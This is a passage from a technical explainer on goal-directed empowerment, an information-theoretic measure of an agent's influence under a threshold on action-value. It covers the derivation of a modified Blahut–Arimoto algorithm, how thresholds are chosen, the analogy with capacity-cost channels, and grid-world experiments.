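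The table also shows that GDE falls faster as the threshold rises. Raising the threshold from −2 to −1.5 reduces GDE by 0.38 bits, and raising it from −1.5 to −1 removes the remaining 1.62 bits. In general, a graph of GDE against the threshold can bend downwards but never upwards, because if an agent mixes two probing distributions half and half, the mean action-value is halfway between theirs and the mutual information is at least halfway.

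### A floor under the average

The threshold applies to the average over all sequences, so individual sequences can fall below it. In the example, the action worth −3 keeps a probability of one sixteenth although the threshold is −1.5, because the better actions raise the average. The probing distribution is used only to score the state, so the agent would not take this action one time in sixteen, but the state's score includes some credit for the agent being able to take it.

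*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) uses a stricter approach called feasible empowerment, which excludes any action sequence that the agent's starting budget doesn't cover before calculating empowerment. A similar filter in the four-action example would remove every action worth less than −1.5. Only the first action would remain, so the agent would have 0 bits of empowerment instead of 1.62.

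The better approach depends on the consequences of a bad sequence. If the agent would only arrive a little late, an average is reasonable, since the agent keeps credit for options that are slightly too slow. If the agent would break something that nobody can repair, a designer would probably want the filter. GDE gives such a sequence a low probability when its action-value is very low. But in a world without noise, GDE never removes a sequence completely if that sequence is the only way to reach some state and the threshold is below the best value.

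### Deriving the solution

The derivation is simplest with natural logarithms, which measure information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). From here on, a stands for a whole action sequence and Q(a) for its action-value in the state s.

Catenacci Volpi and Polani turn the constrained problem into an unconstrained one by adding a term for each condition, a standard technique named after Joseph-Louis Lagrange:

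L = I(A;S′) + μ · [ Σ p(a)Q(a) − Q̄ ] + λ · [ 1 − Σ p(a) ].

The multiplier λ makes the probabilities add up to one. The multiplier μ is the trade-off parameter, which sets how much a point of action-value weighs against a nat of information. Because the threshold is an inequality, μ has to obey the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the usual rules for such problems:

μ ≥ 0 and μ · [ Q̄ − Σ p(a)Q(a) ] = 0.

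The second condition requires at least one of the two factors to be zero. If μ is zero, the action-value has no effect and the solution is ordinary empowerment. If μ is positive, the mean action-value has to equal the threshold, because meeting the threshold already reduces the influence the agent is maximising, and exceeding it would not increase that influence.

The next step uses the observer from the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm, who sees the resulting state and guesses which sequence the agent took. With the observer's guess q(a|s′) held fixed, the objective is easy to differentiate with respect to each probability. Setting the derivative to zero gives

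Σ P(s′|s,a) ln q(a|s′) − ln p(a) − 1 + μQ(a) − λ = 0, summed over s′.

Solving for p(a) gives

p(a) ∝ exp[ Σ P(s′|s,a) ln q(a|s′) + μQ(a) ].

Bayes' rule supplies the best guess q from the previous round's probabilities. Substituting it leaves a short update rule:

new p(a) = old p(a) · exp[ d(a) + μQ(a) ] / Z.

Z rescales the probabilities so that they sum to one. As in the ordinary algorithm, d(a) measures how much the results of sequence a differ from the average results, but now in nats. The only addition is μQ(a). Each round therefore favours sequences that are recognisable from their results or good for the task, and most strongly favours those that are both.

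In the four-action example, every action has its own result, so d(a) is −ln p(a). The old probability cancels, and the new probability is proportional to exp[μQ(a)]. With μ = ln 3, or about 1.10, this is 3 to the power of Q(a). The four weights are 1/3, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/27, in the ratio 9 : 3 : 3 : 1. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the probabilities in the table after a single round.

### What the multiplier means

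The update stops changing the probabilities when d(a) + μQ(a) is the same for every sequence with nonzero probability. For the result to be optimal, no sequence with zero probability can have a higher total. *On Properties of the Support of Capacity-Achieving Distributions* (2016), which studies communication channels with a limit on average cost, explains why conditions of this kind are enough to identify the optimum. Mutual information is concave in the input probabilities and the average cost is linear, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

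For ordinary empowerment, where μ is zero, this means that every sequence in use is equally informative. With a binding threshold, the condition becomes

d(a) = GDE + μ · [ Q̄ − Q(a) ].

An action sequence has to be more informative than average if its action-value is below the threshold, and can be less informative if it is above. The multiplier μ sets how much more information a sequence must contribute for each point of action-value it loses. In the example, μ is ln 3 nats, or 1.58 bits, per point. The best action contributes 0.83 bits when the agent takes it, the two middle ones 2.42 bits each, and the worst 4 bits.

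The multiplier is also the slope of GDE plotted against the threshold. At a threshold of −1.5, raising the threshold by 0.01 points would lower GDE by about 0.016 bits.

### The modified algorithm

Catenacci Volpi and Polani call their procedure the GDE-Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. For a given state and μ, it first calculates the optimal action-values with a standard planning method, then uses them to calculate the value Q(a) of every h-step sequence. It then starts from equal probabilities and runs like the ordinary algorithm, but with the new update rule.

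In the goal-directed algorithm, the information can fall from one round to the next, which never happens in the ordinary algorithm. In the four-action example, it starts at 2 bits and drops to 1.62. The combined quantity, information plus μ times the mean action-value, never falls.

The earlier agent that can wait or push shows how the method handles noise. A push moves it half the time. Suppose it loses a point at every step until a push succeeds. It needs two pushes on average, so pushing has an action-value of −2 and waiting −3. Ordinary empowerment is 0.322 bits, reached by pushing with probability 0.40, which gives a mean action-value of −2.6. Setting the threshold for that mean at −2.5 raises the probability of pushing to 0.5 and lowers the influence to 0.311 bits. The multiplier is 0.144. Waiting then has an exponent of 0.288 − 3 × 0.144 = −0.144, and pushing has 0.144 − 2 × 0.144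 = −0.144. Because the exponents are equal, another round would leave the probabilities unchanged.

The algorithm takes μ as given, but the definition specifies a threshold for the mean action-value. Catenacci Volpi and Polani first check whether ordinary empowerment already meets the threshold. If it doesn't, they solve numerically for the μ that makes the mean equal to the threshold. The search is simple because a larger μ never lowers the mean. Li and Cai (2019) prove this for the equivalent problem with costs in *A Blahut-Arimoto Type Algorithm for Computing Classical-Quantum Channel Capacity*. In the four-action example, μ = 1 gives a mean of −1.54, which is too low, and μ = 1.5 gives −1.36, which is higher than necessary. Repeatedly halving the interval between these values of μ gives 1.10.

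Each trial value of μ requires a complete run of the algorithm. *Variations on a Theme by Blahut and Arimoto* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2023) avoids this in a related data compression problem by adjusting the multiplier within every round. A similar change might speed up GDE when the designer starts from a threshold.

The search fails in one case where a solution exists, which is when the threshold equals the value of the best sequence, as in the third row of the table. The mean then approaches the threshold as μ grows but never reaches it. Catenacci Volpi and Polani conclude that no distribution meets the threshold if the equation for μ has no solution. This is true for thresholds above the best value, but not for a threshold equal to it.

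### Bits and nats

The paper uses logarithms inconsistently. One formula in its derivation combines the exponential function with a base-2 logarithm, and others don't specify a base. Anyone who programs the mixed formula as written will add an information term in bits to μQ(a) and then raise e to that sum.

Using bits instead of nats would change the meaning of μ. The algorithm would settle where a point of action-value is worth μ bits, so the four-action example would need μ = 1.58 instead of 1.10. The probabilities and the GDE at a given threshold would be the same.

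The mixed formula also changes the size of each step. *Computing Capacity-Cost Functions for Continuous Channels in Wasserstein Space* (Li, Andrei and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of updates in which a step size multiplies the whole exponent, and a step size of 1 gives the classical algorithm. The mixed formula corresponds to a step size of 1.44. In the four-action example, each round would overshoot the solution by 44% of the previous error, so the updates would still converge.

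Mixing the units is therefore harmless unless someone compares values of μ between programs that use different conventions. Here μ is in nats per point of action-value, and GDE is in bits.

### Outcomes count, not actions

Now suppose that the two middle actions lead to the same state. The agent still has four actions, and their action-values are unchanged, but they lead to only three different states. Without a threshold, its empowerment falls from 2 bits to log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. With a threshold of −1.5, GDE falls from 1.62 bits to about 1.30.

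The old probabilities would still meet the threshold, but they would carry only 1.25 bits. The best distribution now gives the first action 0.616, the two middle actions 0.268 between them, and the last 0.116, with μ = 0.83. How the 0.268 is split between the middle actions makes no difference. *Binomial Channel* (2024) notes that, for channels in general, the best distribution over outputs is unique even when several input distributions produce it.

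The division of probability between the two actions matters if they differ in value. Suppose one of them is a worse way to reach the shared state, worth −2.6 instead of −2. Ordinary empowerment is still 1.58 bits, but the mean action-value is −2 if the agent uses only the better action and −2.2 if it uses only the worse one. The agent can therefore meet a threshold of −2 without losing any influence. The ordinary algorithm, however, starts with equal probabilities and keeps them equal for actions that have the same results, so it returns a distribution with a mean of −2.1. Comparing this mean with the threshold would wrongly suggest that the agent had to give up some influence. As Li and Cai's analysis implies, the right test uses the distribution with the highest mean action-value among those that maximise empowerment.

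Because GDE counts outcomes, it can also give credit for options that have nothing to do with the task. The threshold only limits how much an option can set the task back, so an irrelevant option can pass if it interferes little. For example, every setting of the dial with 64 positions delays the agent by the same amount, so all 64 have the same action-value. If the threshold tolerates that delay, standing next to the dial is still worth at least 6 bits.

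### An older problem with a new cost

Engineers had studied almost the same problem for decades before GDE. A radio transmitter can send more information if it uses more power, so engineers ask how much it can send within a power limit. Claude Shannon showed how to define capacity under a limit on average input cost, as *Efficient Approximation of Channel Capacities* (2014) recounts. *Computation of channel capacity and rate-distortion functions* (Blahut, 1972) introduced Blahut's version of the algorithm and also gave a method for constrained capacities. Catenacci Volpi and Polani cite Blahut's paper as a source for calculating ordinary empowerment, and derive their constrained version separately.

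In the notation of Li, Andrei and colleagues, the capacity at a cost limit B is

C(B) = max over p(x) of I(X;Y), subject to Σ p(x)b(x) ≤ B,

where b(x) is the cost of sending symbol x. To turn this into GDE, let each symbol be an action sequence, and let its cost be the amount by which its action-value falls short of the best sequence's. The four actions then cost 0, 1, 1 and 2 points. A threshold of −1.5 becomes a limit of 0.5 on the average cost. Maximising influence above a floor on action-value and maximising it below a ceiling on cost are the same problem.

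GDE therefore inherits the main mathematical properties of channel capacity under a cost limit. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Channels with input constraints. Gaussian channels* proves that this capacity is a concave function of the limit and never falls as the limit rises. If the limit is below the cost of every symbol, no code exists, not even one with a single message. In GDE, this corresponds to a threshold that no sequence can reach.

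Li and Cai's convergence proof also applies here, since the channels with quantum outputs that they study include ordinary channels as a special case. After t rounds, the combined quantity is within log(n)/t of its maximum, where n is the number of inputs. An agent with five actions and a horizon of two has 25 sequences, so about 465 rounds guarantee an error below 0.01 bits. Actual runs can be much shorter. In *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an earlier version of the study by Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues, ordinary empowerment typically converged in three or four rounds in a noiseless grid world.

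Earlier work on empowerment had also limited input cost. In their 2013 introduction, Salge and colleagues included a limit on the power of an agent's actions, which concerns physical effort, for agents with continuous movements. Catenacci Volpi and Polani added a cost that comes from the agent's task and takes account of its whole future. An action that needs no effort can still have a high cost if it leads away from the goal. Because every state has its own action-values, the same sequence of movements can have a low cost in one place and a high cost in another, and a map of GDE shows where a particular goal leaves the agent with little influence.

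The analogy is weaker in one respect, because a transmitter uses its channel many times to send a single message. In MIT OpenCourseWare's notes, the average cost of the symbols in each message must stay within the limit. The notes show that limiting the expected cost instead gives the same capacity, because the average cost over a long message is close to the expected cost. An agent, however, may pass through a state only once. The mean action-value in GDE is then an average over sequences the agent might have chosen, and the value it actually gets may be far from that mean.

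### What the agent has to know

The calculation assumes an agent that knows the transition probabilities of its world, observes its state completely, and has a finite set of states and actions. Catenacci Volpi and Polani study planning without learning. An error in the agent's model would affect its estimates of both influence and value. An agent that underestimated how often it slips, for example, would usually overestimate its influence and the value of action sequences that depend on precise movements.

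The action-values also have to be available in advance, so the agent or its designer must solve the original task before calculating GDE. Once the best way to reach the goal is known, GDE can show how many other ways are nearly as good, but it cannot help an agent find out how to reach its goal. Catenacci Volpi and Polani expect that approximations developed for ordinary empowerment will allow GDE to be extended to continuous worlds. For agents that cannot see their whole state, they suggest starting from existing work on planning under partial observation.

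Because the threshold applies to optimal action-values, an agent can keep losing points without ever falling below it. The value of a sequence includes the return the agent would earn afterwards if it then pursued the task as well as possible, but an agent that also seeks influence may not do that. For example, when the agent is four steps from its goal, standing still for one step has a value of −5, so a threshold of −5 allows it. At the next step the agent is in the same state with the same threshold, so it can stand still again. It could do this for a hundred steps and lose a hundred points.

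## How should the threshold be chosen?

A designer who uses GDE has to choose a threshold for every state, because the definition does not fix one. In the example with four actions, worth −1, −2, −2 and −3, the choice has these effects:

| Threshold | μ (nats per point) | Probability of the best action | Probability of the worst action | GDE (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 or lower | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 2 |
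| −1.5 | 1.10 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 1.62 |
| −1.2 | 2.20 | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.94 |
| −1 | Infinite | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Above −1 | No solution | – | – | – |

Useful thresholds run from −2, the mean action-value the agent achieves with full empowerment, to −1, the value of its best action. Raising the threshold through the last fifth of this range, from −1.2 to −1, reduces empowerment by 0.94 bits, almost half of the total. A designer who wants the agent to keep some choice should therefore set the threshold well below −1.

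With noise, μ can stay finite even at the top of the range. For the agent that can wait or push, waiting scores one point less than pushing. Waiting adds at most 1 bit of information, because a failed push looks the same as waiting. Any μ above 1 bit (0.69 nats) per point therefore puts all the probability on pushing.

### Where the ceiling lies

The top of the range is the value of the best h-step sequence. In a noisy world, this can be lower than the state's optimal value. In the lamp example, the optimal value is 1 point, but every fixed sequence is worth 0.5 points. A designer who set the threshold 0.4 points below the optimal value would require 0.6 points, which no fixed sequence achieves. Subtracting the allowance from the value of the best sequence avoids this. A longer horizon can lower the top of the range but never raise it, because an agent that reacts can always do what a fixed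 sequence would have done. At a horizon of one step, the top of the range equals the optimal value.

### Why each state has its own threshold

Catenacci Volpi and Polani considered a single global threshold on the action-value averaged over all states and sequences. They rejected it because many combinations of probing distributions could produce the same average, and nothing would determine how much each state should contribute. States also differ in how much empowerment they offer and in which sequences achieve it.

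They also considered setting each threshold a constant amount below the state's average action-value, but rejected this because the world's dynamics vary so much from place to place that the resulting adjustments would be hard to compare. If "average" refers to the unconstrained probing distribution, every threshold would also lie at or below the bottom of the useful range and so have no effect.

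A constant allowance below the best sequence would have an effect, but the results would still be hard to compare. Suppose a second state also offers four different results, but mistakes there lose four times as much value, so the actions are worth −1, −5, −5 and −9. An allowance of half a point leaves the agent 1.62 bits of influence in the first state and 0.67 bits in the second. At that allowance, the marginal gain in influence per point of action-value given up is 1.58 bits in the first state but only 0.98 bits in the second.

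In their experiments, Catenacci Volpi and Polani instead use the same μ in every state. As they point out, the thresholds can still differ. With μ at 1.10, the threshold is −1.5 in the first state but −1.10 in the second, where the agent keeps only 0.19 bits. If the first state were ten steps further from the goal, all its action-values would be 10 points lower. The probabilities and the GDE would stay the same, but the threshold would be −11.5.

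Using the same μ in every state can be justified from the definitions. Suppose the designer fixes only the average action-value over all states and maximizes the average influence. This problem has a single multiplier, and it splits into one problem per state, each with the same μ. A global threshold then does determine what happens in each state. In the two-state example, allowing a loss of half a point in each state gives 2.30 bits in total. Setting μ to 0.76 in both states allows a loss of 0.64 points in the first and 0.36 in the second, and gives 2.34 bits for the same total loss.

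Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues made a similar choice in *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018). Soft actor-critic, a widely used method for training robots and other agents, rewards them for acting unpredictably as well as for succeeding. The researchers use one multiplier to constrain the average entropy of the agent's actions, and let the entropy vary between states. They reason that an agent should act more randomly where the best action is uncertain and more predictably where one action is clearly better.

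### The trade-off parameter as a price

The multiplier μ converts action-value into units of influence, so its effect depends on the scale of the rewards. If the designer doubles every reward, the four action-values become −2, −4, −4 and −6, and a μ of 0.55 gives the same probabilities as 1.10 did before. A value of μ that makes one agent focus strongly on its task may therefore have little effect on another, and comparing values of μ between tasks makes sense only if the rewards use the same scale.

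This dependence has caused problems elsewhere. Rescaling the rewards changes a policy that trades reward against entropy, although it leaves an ordinary optimal policy unchanged. In the original soft actor-critic, described in *Soft Actor-Critic* (2018), the reward scale was the only setting that needed tuning, and the best value differed from task to task. When the scale was too small, the agent acted almost at random.

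The expected loss at a given μ also depends on the number of options. Suppose one action is worth −1 and all the others are worth −2 and lead to different states. If μ is 1.10, the best action is three times as likely as each alternative. The expected loss is then 0.5 points with three alternatives and 0.95 points with 63.

Mohammadpour, Frejinger and Bacon (2024), in *Decoupling regularization from the action space*, study this effect in agents that earn a bonus for entropy. The weight on the bonus, called the temperature, corresponds to 1/μ. In one test, an agent lost a point for every step until it reached the far corner of a grid. The researchers added dimensions to the grid while keeping the temperature the same. With more than six dimensions, the agent took extremely long to arrive, because the many available actions made wandering too attractive. They propose dividing the temperature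 by the logarithm of the number of actions. The equivalent change to GDE would make μ three times as high in a state with 64 results as in a state with four, and cut the loss from 0.95 to 0.70 points.

Whether GDE needs this correction is debatable. Mohammadpour and colleagues argue that changing the description of a robot's actions should not change how the robot behaves. But GDE counts distinguishable results and ignores duplicate actions, so a state with more results does offer more influence. The correction makes more sense when most of the results are worthless, like the settings of the dial.

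### Average, per-sequence and worst-case floors

A designer could replace GDE's average floor with a stricter one that applies to each sequence separately, like the filter in feasible empowerment. In the four-action example, the agent would have 2 bits with a floor of −3, 1.58 bits with a floor of −2, and 0 bits with any floor above −2, since only the best action would remain. With the average floor, the agent has 2 bits at both −3 and −2.

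A per-sequence floor is sensitive to small errors. If the designer set it at −2 and underestimated the scores of the two middle actions by 0.01 points, the agent's measured influence would drop from 1.58 bits to zero. With an average floor, the same error would barely change the result.

A worst-case floor would be stricter, because it would judge each sequence by its worst result. For the agent that can wait or push, both actions have a worst case of −3, since a failed push is no better than waiting. A worst-case floor of −2.5 would therefore exclude both, whereas a per-sequence floor at the same level would allow pushing, which is worth −2 on average.

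The agent never carries out the probing distribution, so the type of floor only affects which options count towards a state's score. In the four-action example, the worst action hardly affects the score. Without it, and with the average floor still at −1.5, the best probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, and the score falls from 1.62 bits to 1.5.

The difference can matter more when an option is disastrous and the threshold is loose. If the worst action were worth −100, a threshold of −1.5 would give it a probability of about 10⁻³⁰, but a threshold of −10 would give it about 8%. A designer can prevent this by removing every sequence below an absolute minimum, then applying the average floor to the rest. All these figures are calculated from the definition, not experimental results.

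### Fixing a price or fixing a target

A designer can fix μ and accept whatever thresholds result, or fix the thresholds and have a program find μ. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for fixing the target whenever it is a requirement. They write that a coefficient "has no meaning on its own", whereas a target has the same units as the quantity it limits. In one example, they needed seven training runs to find a coefficient that set at least half of a neural network's parameters to zero. In another, they tried 20 coefficients across six orders of magnitude, and none hit the target. A program that adjusted the coefficient during training hit the target with 15 of 20 settings.

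Ramirez and colleagues accept that a fixed weight may suit a mere preference, but warn that in some problems no weight leads to the desired target. This problem does not arise for GDE within a single state. There, the graph of GDE against the threshold never bends upwards, so every threshold below the top of the useful range corresponds to some finite weight μ.

Haarnoja and colleagues changed soft actor-critic so that the designer sets a minimum average entropy instead of a fixed temperature. The program raises the temperature when the agent is too predictable and lowers it when the agent is too random. According to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), this is still the usual method. It maximises return subject to a minimum entropy, while GDE maximises influence subject to a minimum action-value. The two give the same answer in the four-action example because each action has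 a different result, so influence equals entropy. An entropy target of 1.62 bits gives a temperature of 0.91 (1/1.10) and the same four probabilities as GDE.

Automatic tuning can go wrong when the agent would stay above the floor anyway. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithm with Truly-satisfied Inequality Constraint* (2023) points out that the usual method holds entropy at the target when it should only keep it from falling below. With a threshold of −2.5, a GDE program with this flaw would set μ to −1.10 and lower the mean action-value from −2 to −2.5, and the agent would lose influence as well. Requiring μ to be at least zero prevents this.

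An unreachable target causes a different failure, in which the multiplier μ grows without limit. Ramirez and colleagues regard this as a useful warning sign. For GDE the sign is ambiguous, because μ can also grow without limit when the threshold equals the value of the best sequence. Comparing the threshold with that value first is simpler.

### Targets relative to the best performance

Many researchers express such requirements as constrained Markov decision processes, in which an agent maximises one quantity while keeping the expected total of another above or below a limit. *Discovering Policies with DOMiNO* (Zahavy, Schroecker and colleagues, 2022) uses this approach to train a set of policies that differ as much as possible while each earns at least a chosen fraction of the best return. With the fraction set at 90%, a simulated walker learned to stand on both legs, on either leg, and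 while stamping. Changing the fraction smoothly shifted the balance between variety and performance, whereas using fixed weights made the result jump between extremes in which one of the two was lost entirely.

Setting the threshold at a fraction of the best return does not work for GDE if returns are negative. If an agent is four steps from its goal and its best return is −4, a 90% threshold would be −3.6, which is better than the optimum. Setting the threshold at a fraction of the way through the useful range would avoid this problem. For a range from −2 to −1, the halfway threshold is −1.5. The agent's influence at the halfway point stays the same if the designer rescales the rewards or adds a constant to every action-value.

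There are then at least three ways to carry a threshold over from one state to another. In the first state of the earlier example, the threshold is −1.5 and GDE is 1.62 bits. The rules give very different results in the second state, where mistakes cost four times as much:

| What stays the same | Threshold in the second state | μ | GDE (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ | −1.10 | 1.10 | 0.19 |
| Allowance below the best sequence | −1.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
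| Position within the useful range | −3.00 | 0.27 | 1.62 |

An equal μ gives the most influence for a given total loss. An equal allowance limits the loss in each state to a known amount. An equal position does not depend on the units of reward, but in this case it allows a loss of two points where mistakes lose a lot of reward. This comparison is inferred from the definitions. Catenacci Volpi and Polani used only an equal μ in their experiments.

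### Weights that change during training

Recent work often lets a program adjust such weights as it learns. *Adaptive Correlation-Weighted Intrinsic Rewards for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) observes that designers usually fix the weight on an intrinsic reward by hand, although the best value may vary between tasks, stages of training and states. *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions* (2025) uses a learned multiplier that varies from state to state. GDE would need something similar to enforce a separate threshold in each state of a world with too many states to list.

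*Unsupervised Skill Discovery as Exploration for Learning Agile Locomotion* (2025) presents a method that learns how much to reward a robot for diverse behaviour, using only its success at the task as a guide. This would not work for GDE with a fixed goal and known action-values, because raising μ never lowers the mean action-value. Nothing would stop the method from raising μ until the agent lost all influence that required accepting a lower action-value.

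Researchers who train language models by reinforcement learning face a related problem, because a model's outputs can become too uniform or too random. *On Entropy Control in LLM-RL Algorithms* (2025) reports a run in which a constant weight on entropy worked at first, but entropy fluctuated drastically after step 200. The remedy was to adjust the weight to keep entropy within a band. In *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026), the designer schedules entropy over the whole of training.

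*Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026) questions whether the overall level of entropy is the right thing to control. It finds that high entropy is neither necessary nor sufficient for good results, and argues that results depend instead on how the variety is divided between successful and failed answers. These studies concern randomness, not influence, but a floor on average action-value has a similar weakness, because good options can make up for bad ones.

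### Keeping track of past losses

Under all of these rules, a state's threshold doesn't depend on what the agent has already lost, which is why the agent four steps from its goal could keep standing still. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes agents that update their target after every step. The designer specifies an acceptable range for the expected total over the whole run, and the program calculates which expected totals are achievable from each state. The agent then adjusts for what it has gained or lost and adopts a new target that it can still meet.

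Suppose the agent's total has to be at least −6. If it stands still once, it can lose 5 more points. If it stands still twice, it can lose only 4 more, so it must take the shortest route. When the result of an action is uncertain, the agent can adopt different targets for the states it might reach, as long as they average out to the right value. Dima and colleagues prove that an agent with an accurate model always meets its target in expectation if the target is achievable at the start. They assume that the agent never returns to an earlier state, which a designer can ensure by including the time in the state description and setting a time limit.

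Such a target would stop a GDE agent from losing points indefinitely, but it would have to apply to the agent's actual policy instead of the probing distribution.

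## What happens when an agent trades influence against its task?

GDE gives every state a score, but an agent also needs a rule for choosing its next action. Agents that seek ordinary empowerment use greedy ascent, moving to whichever neighbouring state scores highest. Catenacci Volpi and Polani point out that greedy ascent on GDE may not lead an agent to its goal. They designed a policy that combines GDE with action-values and tested it in a series of grid worlds.

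### Why climbing GDE does not reach the goal

GDE measures how much influence an agent keeps while meeting its threshold, not how close the agent is to finishing. In the example with four actions, a state ten steps further from the goal has the same GDE as the original state if μ is the same in both. An agent that acts to increase GDE therefore has no reason to move from the distant state to the nearer one.

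The rule can also lead the agent away from its goal. There are usually many acceptable ways to start a long journey but few to finish one, so GDE tends to fall as the agent approaches the goal. If the designer raises μ to make the agent more determined, GDE drops to almost zero nearly everywhere, leaving the agent little gradient to follow.

### The GDE policy

Catenacci Volpi and Polani's policy looks one step ahead and picks the action with the highest value of

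score(s,a) = expected value of [ r + GDE(s′) + μ · M(s′) ].

Here r is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state, and M(s′) is the mean action-value of the probing distribution in s′. GDE is measured in nats to match μ. In the example, the nearer state has a GDE of 1.12 nats and a mean action-value of −1.5, so with μ at 1.10 it contributes −0.52 to the score. The distant state contributes −11.51, so the agent now has a strong reason to prefer the nearer one.

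The sum also determines when the agent will give up influence. A step that raises the mean action-value by one point adds μ to the score, so the agent takes the step if that loses it less than μ nats of influence. Otherwise, it stays where it is.

The action-values in the formula assume that the agent behaves optimally from then on, so they overestimate what an agent following the GDE policy will achieve. Catenacci Volpi and Polani first tried to correct for this by calculating the action-values of the GDE policy itself, using them to recalculate GDE, deriving a new policy from the result, and repeating the process. The solutions kept oscillating, so the two researchers calculate the policy in a single pass instead.

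They don't explain the oscillation, but a plausible reason is that the agent pauses when it expects to head for the goal later, because pausing then loses only one point. Once the calculation accounts for the agent pausing at every step, pausing appears to bring a very large loss, so the new policy heads straight for the goal. Under that policy, pausing again appears to lose only one point, and the cycle repeats. Related methods that add up reward and information in a single recursion do converge.

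Oddly, μ multiplies the action-values but not the immediate reward. This makes no difference when every available move has the same reward, as most do in these grids. Where rewards differ, the policy is slightly wrong at both extremes.

When μ is zero, the agent should maximize only empowerment, but the immediate reward still counts in full. If entering the goal earns 0 and any other move earns −1, the agent will give up as much as one nat of influence to enter the goal. A very large μ should make the agent maximize only return, but it leaves the immediate reward with almost no weight. Suppose one move loses 1.5 points now and 3 later, while another loses 1 now and 3.2 later. The second move is better because it loses 4.2 points in total rather than 4.5. Ignoring any difference in influence, the policy chooses the first whenever μ is above 2.5. Multiplying the immediate reward by μ as well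 would remove both errors.

### The cost of influence on a small grid

All the experiments use a grid world in which the agent can move north, east, south or west, or stay where it is. Unless stated otherwise, a move succeeds with probability 0.8 and slips to each side with probability 0.1. If the agent runs into a wall, it stays in its cell. The agent loses a point at every step, except at the goal, where the reward is 0. It knows all of this in advance, and μ is the same in every cell.

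The first world is a nine-by-nine grid with walls, where the agent looks two steps ahead. Catenacci Volpi and Polani report the mean action-value of the probing distributions, averaged over all cells. They define regret as the optimal value minus this mean.

| μ | Mean action-value | Regret | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8.40 | 1.78 | Climbs ordinary empowerment |
| 0.25 | −8.08 | 1.46 | Always reaches the goal, through empowered cells where possible |
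| 128 | −6.63 | 0.01 | Follows the optimal policy |

(The regrets for 0.25 and 128 follow from the reported means.)

At μ = 0, the agent has an average of 1.93 bits of influence. Slips and walls keep this below the 3.70 bits it would have in open space without noise. As μ rises, influence and regret both fall towards zero. At μ = 128, the agent has almost no influence in most cells, but it keeps about 0.4 bits in four cells because several two-step sequences are equally good there. Catenacci Volpi and Polani suggest using such curves to compare tasks by how much influence an agent must give up to reach a given standard.

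The curve shows the regret of the probing distribution, not of the agent's behaviour. At μ = 0, an agent that settles in a highly empowered cell loses a point for every step it stays there, yet its regret on this curve is only 1.78, because the curve covers two steps of probing followed by the best possible route to the goal. At μ = 0.25, regret has fallen by less than a fifth, but the agent already reaches the goal every time.

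In *Actions Speak Louder Than Words*, Wu, Chen and Gündüz (2025) study an agent that does a task while sending messages to an observer, who sees only the states that result from its actions. They ask how many bits per step the agent can send if its long-run average reward must reach a chosen level. This is close to GDE with a one-step horizon, except that the agent has to carry out the varied actions instead of merely having them available, so the result includes any reward lost by taking them. The calculation uses the share of time the agent spends in each state taking each action, so if the agent lingers in a state, every step there counts towards its average reward.

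Wu and colleagues prove that this version is a convex optimisation problem, which standard methods can solve. As with GDE, a graph of influence against the required reward can bend downwards but never upwards.

One of their test worlds is small enough to work through by hand. A player turns a wheel with three regions, worth 5, 0 and −5 points, and chooses the direction of each turn. One time in five, the wheel doesn't move. A player who only wants points goes back and forth between 5 and 0 and averages 2.5 points per turn, but the choices are completely predictable, so they convey no information. A player who chooses directions at random conveys 0.8 bits per turn and averages 0 points. A player who takes the better direction nine times in ten conveys 0.375 bits and averages 1.91 points, giving up less than a quarter of the reward to keep nearly half of the influence.

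In a larger game with 27 states, where a player moves a board to catch falling balls, Wu and colleagues trained a program that sent 0.2 bits per step without errors. Its average reward fell from 1.66 to 1.5. These worlds are as small as Catenacci Volpi and Polani's, but somebody running the agent would notice the drop in reward.

### Corridors with little influence

The second grid is a 23-by-23 maze with several rooms, where the agent looks two steps ahead and μ is 1. A map of GDE shows a straight line of low-scoring cells through the middle of each of three rooms. Ordinary empowerment should not dip there, because these cells are in open space.

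The lines follow the most direct routes to the goal. Suppose moves never fail and the agent looks one step ahead. If the exit from the room is straight ahead, one move brings the agent closer, staying put scores one point lower than that move, and the other three moves score two points lower. If the exit is diagonally across the room, two moves bring the agent closer and two take it further away. Without a task, the agent has 2.32 bits of influence in either position. With μ at 1, it has 1.79 bits when the exit is straight ahead and 1.90 bits when it is diagonal. As μ grows, its influence approaches 0 bits when the exit is straight ahead but 1 bit when it is diagonal, because an agent with a diagonal route can still choose between two equally good moves.

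The dip deepens closer to the goal, where fewer alternative routes remain. Catenacci Volpi and Polani conclude that GDE is low wherever the agent has to be precise to perform well enough. A map of GDE could be useful even if nobody uses it to control the agent, because it would show an engineer where a robot's task leaves it little room for manoeuvre even though its physical surroundings leave it plenty.

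### Stopping at the tunnel

On a 12-by-12 grid, the goal is at the edge of the world and the shortest way to it leads through a narrow tunnel. The way around is much longer. The agent looks four steps ahead, and its behaviour depends on μ:

| μ | Mean action-value | Behaviour at the tunnel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | −14.61 | Stops at the entrance |
| 0.04 | −14.49 | Stops one cell inside |
| 0.17 | −13.88 | Passes through and reaches the goal |

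The one-step rule accounts for this. In a tunnel, one move in five fails, so each cell of progress saves 1.25 points on average. At μ = 0.03 that saving is worth roughly 0.05 bits of influence, and the agent stops if going on would lose more than that. At μ = 0.17 it is worth about 0.31 bits, enough to offset the influence lost to the surrounding walls. The agent may also stop short of a goal in the open if the goal is next to a wall.

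Catenacci Volpi and Polani describe the agent as cautious, like somebody who avoids confined spaces because there is no quick way out if something goes wrong. In their interpretation, the agent waits where it could pursue either its present goal or a new one that might replace it, without committing to either. A higher μ then resembles a stronger belief that the present goal is the real one. They acknowledge that an agent with a low μ sometimes fails to reach its goal.

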